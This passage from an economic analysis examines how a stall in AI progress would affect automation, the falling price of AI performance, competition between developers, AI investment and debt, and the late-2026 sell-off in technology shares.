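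The models disagree mainly about what share of tasks AI will eventually do, and much less about what happens when it does them. Acemoglu fixes that share at a low level, Korinek and Suh vary it, and GATE lets compute push it towards 100%. A stall would settle the disagreement in favour of a fixed share, but it would not make Acemoglu's 0.66% right, because that figure also depends on how useful AI was in its early years and how cheap it becomes.

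### How expensive AI labour is

Stagnant compute prices slow automation only if the cost of AI is stopping companies from using it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon, the length at which they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. That share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. Models need two attempts on average at this success rate, which brings the cost to about 6% of a person's. The price of compute would have to rise about 17-fold before a person was cheaper.

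This leaves out the cost of checking. Suppose, hypothetically, that checking each attempt takes a person a fifth of the time the task would. Two attempts then cost 46% as much as doing the task by hand, with checking accounting for 40 of those percentage points. Free compute would lower the total only to 40%. Better reliability would save this company much more than cheaper chips, so for this kind of work a freeze in capability does more harm than a freeze in compute prices.

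Cost matters more at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. Cheaper hardware has slowed this rise. If hardware performance per dollar improves 1.43-fold a year and developers pass on the saving, the cost would have risen 4.3- to 26-fold a year without that improvement. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access could concentrate among a smaller group of organisations with large budgets.

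Those organisations gain more from their money on some tasks than on others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores improve only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues hold the cost of running the test constant. Holding cost constant makes much less difference on mathematics and software problems. A company that couldn't afford rising prices would therefore have fallen behind much faster on science questions than on mathematics or software.

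Chips can also become more useful without becoming faster at arithmetic. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A forecaster who measured only peak operations per dollar could wrongly conclude that AI labour had stopped getting cheaper.

### Gains that don't need better models

Most companies are far from making full use of existing AI. The OECD reported in December 2026 that 60% to 75% of adults in most of the countries it examined use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it for work every day, according to Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’*. If capability froze now, companies would still need years to reorganise jobs, connect AI to their data and find out which tasks it does well.

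However, low use doesn't prove that large gains are still to come. Some people may have tried AI at work and found it unreliable, and a stall wouldn't fix that. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly 60% of people are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, so concern may be slowing adoption too. But a stall might encourage some companies to adopt AI, because they would no longer have a reason to wait for a much better system next year.

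The other source of later gains is that a fixed level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper. How fast is surprisingly uncertain:

| Estimate | What it measures | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest ways to reach a given benchmark score, April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI | Cost of reaching a given level of performance since 2023 | About 13-fold |
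| Zhu, per token | List prices across the market, adjusted for capability, January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Zhu, per completed task | The same, multiplied by the tokens each model uses | No decline established |

The first two estimates track the price of the cheapest model that can do a given job, so they show how much a customer could save by always switching to it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market, including expensive models that most customers would be better off leaving. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices to a capability score for each model and estimated that the price of a given capability fell 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%.

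The data don't establish any decline in the cost of each completed task. All twelve of Zhu's estimates of change per task, and of the gap from a conventional price index, have intervals that include zero, mostly because the data are poor. A model's cost per task depends on how many tokens it writes, but Zhu had only one measurement of that, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. His series also includes just 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest routes to each level of performance, so it can't show that Epoch AI's 13-fold figure is wrong. An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported a decline per task, but the current version withdraws that finding.

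His results per token give reason to doubt that prices would fall after a stall. The price of a model already on sale changes by only about 7% a year. Customers get more for their money because developers release better models at similar prices. If new models stopped being better than the best existing one, customers at the top of the market would benefit only if its price were cut or a cheaper model matched it. The index also did not fall between January and July 2026, though the interval for those months is wide enough to include a moderate decline.

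Two years after a stall began, a given level of AI performance would cost 1% to 4% of its starting price at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, but a little over a third of that price at Zhu's per-token rate. The faster rates would make AI affordable for nearly any task it could do. At the slower rate, companies with thin margins might wait most of a decade before they could afford it.

Gundlach's rates of price decline are also uncertain and might not last. For software engineering, where much of the money is, the 90% interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. Prices fell fastest for the highest scores, by about 31-fold a year on the science questions, and by only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Just after a stall, frontier performance would be the newest, so its price might fall fastest, but the decline should slow as that level of performance became ordinary.

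### How cheaper models would catch up

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that open models are between a few months and a year behind the best closed ones. If the frontier stopped advancing, open models could close that gap in about the same time. In November 2025, they already made up most of the best-value options at low and medium prices, while closed models had the lowest error rates.

How quickly rivals catch up depends on the cause of the stall. If a scaling-law breakdown stops the leader, its extra compute no longer gives it an advantage, and rivals with less compute can reach nearly the same limit. They can also use the leader's published methods and, where its terms or safeguards fail to prevent this, train on its model's answers.

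If the leader has stopped because it can't afford a larger run, a rival with less compute needs better methods to catch up. Take the estimate from earlier that methods improve 2.8-fold a year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could then match a frozen frontier after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 2.8} \approx 2.2 \text{ years}$$

A rival with a hundredth of the compute would need 4.5 years to catch up. If hardware had kept improving 1.43-fold a year, a rival with a constant budget and a tenth of the compute would need only 1.7 years. The leader might also keep raising its budget. If it does so as fast as its rivals, they never catch up on compute, and its financial advantage lasts.

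When rivals catch up, money moves from AI companies to their customers. Part of the past fall in prices came from competition. After removing the effect of hardware and using open models to limit the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to better methods. After a stall, competition could remove the remaining profit margin from the prices of frontier models, but only once. A developer whose price falls threefold needs to sell three times as much to keep the same revenue.

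The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) describes this risk. Intense competition might lead investors to expect lower profit margins, and investment could fall and markets drop abruptly even if AI raises productivity. So a stall could benefit most companies that use AI and still ruin some of the companies that built it.

### What a fall in AI investment would cost

Official bodies have published several estimates of an AI bust. None models a technical stall, but the IMF's October scenario starts with disappointment over AI's productivity or profits, which a stall could cause.

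| Source | What it assumes | Effect relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025, repeated in January 2026 | A moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter credit | Global growth 0.4% lower |
| IMF, October 2026 | A sharp fall in AI investment and a steep drop in asset prices | Global GDP 1.1% lower by 2028, American output 1.8% lower |
| OECD, December 2026 | An AI market crash together with higher energy prices from the war with Iran | Global growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 |

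bdnews24's *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) gives the October figures. 凤凰网, relaying The Wall Street Journal, has a slightly different one, a loss of up to 1.3 percentage points from global growth in 2028 alone. The two could describe the same scenario if the boom first carries output slightly above the baseline. The OECD's two years add up to about 1.3%, close to the IMF's total, but part of that comes from energy prices, so its implied cost of an AI crash is smaller.

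The IMF does not treat the scenario as a forecast or say which of its three AI scenarios is most likely. One of its officials told Reuters that even this shock was unlikely to push growth down to levels associated with a global recession. The IMF measures the losses against a baseline that, as Kurtenbach reports, already assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate.

Imports are the main reason the loss of output would be only 1.8%, even though people credit data centres with much of recent American growth. When an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, investment and imports rise by nearly the same amount, and GDP counts only the difference. The Econbrowser blog post *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) shows that imports of computers and chips have offset much of the contribution from AI investment. If the spending stopped, most of those imports would stop too.

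Much of the damage would therefore happen elsewhere. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware, according to Business Standard. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were over 80% higher than a year earlier. World trade grew 8.3% between 2023 and 2025, but would have grown 4.6% without AI goods.

American households would feel a bust mainly through their shares. Econbrowser uses an estimate that people spend 2.7 cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A $3 trillion fall in the stock market would cut consumption by about $81 billion, or roughly 0.4%. Consumption had grown 2.5% in the previous year, so this alone wouldn't make the economy shrink. The estimate is of little use for predicting the effects of a panic, though, because frightened companies and banks may cut back by more than their losses require.

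Capital Economics, a research company, expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, lowering GDP growth (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). It expects the S&P 500 index of large American companies to end 2027 about 17% below its October 2026 peak.

### Debt and the life of a chip

A fall in share prices does the most harm when borrowed money is involved, because lenders expect repayment whether or not AI earns a profit. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that competition might lead companies into "over-committing resources to investment projects with still uncertain returns" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, *Bank for International Settlements warns of AI “investment bust”*, 2026).

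The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend over $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, about 3.6% of GDP a year. According to 凤凰网, that is a bigger effort than building the railways or the electricity grid. The OECD is concerned about circular financing, in which AI companies invest in, lend to and buy from one another. If one of them fails, its suppliers can lose a customer, an investment and a loan at once.

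How safe the loans are depends partly on how long chips stay valuable, and here the two kinds of stall have opposite effects. Suppose a new chip earns rent at $10,000 a year before running costs, works for six years, and has an owner who discounts future income at 8% a year. The value of its income depends on what happens to rents:

| What happens | Path of the rent | Value of the chip's income |
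|---|---|---|
| Chips keep improving | Falls 21% a year, like the H100's before the 2026 shortage | $27,000 |
| Chips stop improving | Stays level, because nothing better replaces the chip | $48,000 |
| More compute stops helping | Halves at once, then falls 21% a year | $13,500 |

A bank that had lent $20,000 against this chip would be safe in the first two cases and would have lent too much in the third. Stagnant hardware protects the owners of existing chips, although Nvidia would sell fewer replacements. The halving is an invented figure. The size of a real fall would depend on how much computing power developers stopped using for training and how many new customers lower rents attracted.

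The same uncertainty affects reported profits. A company that spreads the cost of $100 billion of chips evenly over six years records an expense of $16.7 billion a year. If the chips are worth running for only three years, it should have recorded $33.3 billion a year, and it overstated its annual profit by $16.7 billion. The high rents that six-year-old chips earned in 2026 support the six-year estimate, but those rents came from a shortage that may not last.

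Some experts have played down the financial danger. In November 2025, Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, argued that credit had driven every major financial crisis of the past 50 years and that this was not yet true of AI, according to City AM's *Tech stocks fall again as AI bubble fears mount*. The same article listed $30 billion of off-balance-sheet borrowing by Meta and $17.5 billion of American bonds from Alphabet. Borrowing has grown a great deal since, which weakens his argument. A stronger argument is that the largest cloud companies entered the boom with plenty of cash, as an analyst at the rating agency Moody's pointed out in October 2026. It doesn't apply to smaller companies such as CoreWeave, whose bonds fell in price that week.

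### The sell-off that began in October 2026

American technology shares reached a record on 6 October 2026, when the Nasdaq Composite index was up nearly 19% for the year. On one day later that month, the index fell 2.6%, and Meta's shares fell nearly 7% after the company raised its planned spending for the year and missed profit expectations, according to The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off*.

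The worst day was 5 November, when Nvidia fell 9.3%, an index of chip companies about 12% and the Nasdaq 5.5%. According to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*, Nvidia had lost nearly $1.4 trillion, or 24% of its value, in a month. By 20 November the Nasdaq had lost all its 2026 gains, according to UA.News' *Nasdaq loses 2026 gains amid AI stock sell-off* (2026). That implies a fall of about 16% from its record. The S&P 500 was down more than 10%, so over half the decline Capital Economics had forecast for the end of 2027 had already happened.

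Investors were clearly worried that AI spending would not pay for itself, but there is much less evidence that they expected AI to stop improving. Other bad news came in the same weeks, including oil above $114 a barrel and an election that gave Congress to a party likely to examine data centres more closely. On 16 November chip shares fell 5.3% after Nvidia's chief executive resigned and as the government announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to Financial Express' *Wall Street reels from AI selloff as Nvidia earnings, Anthropic IPO loom* (2026). Regulators were also reportedly examining Nvidia's accounts.

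Share prices are a poor measure of AI capability. They depend on expected profits, which can collapse even while models improve quickly if competition lowers what AI companies can charge. They also depend on interest rates, because most of the profits investors hope for are years away.

There is real evidence that the market had not been in a bubble. In a pure bubble, buyers pay for an asset mainly because they expect to sell it for more. AI companies had paying customers. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at over $100 billion a year by August, and Nvidia's profits roughly doubled in the year to October. Customers were renting even old chips at high prices, which would be strange if AI were of little use to them. Chip shares were still up about 43% for the year in mid-November. Anthropic's shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading, although they fell about 10%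 the next day.

Much of this evidence measures spending on AI rather than whether it is wise. Nvidia's profits come from that spending, and part of the demand for chips comes from developers using investors' money to train the next model. Revenue from customers outside the industry is better evidence, and so is Redwood Research's finding that AI does some work for a small fraction of what a human would cost. Both support the view that AI is valuable, but they don't show that it is valuable enough to repay several trillion dollars. That depends on how many more tasks AI learns to do and whether its developers can charge for them once cheaper models catch up.
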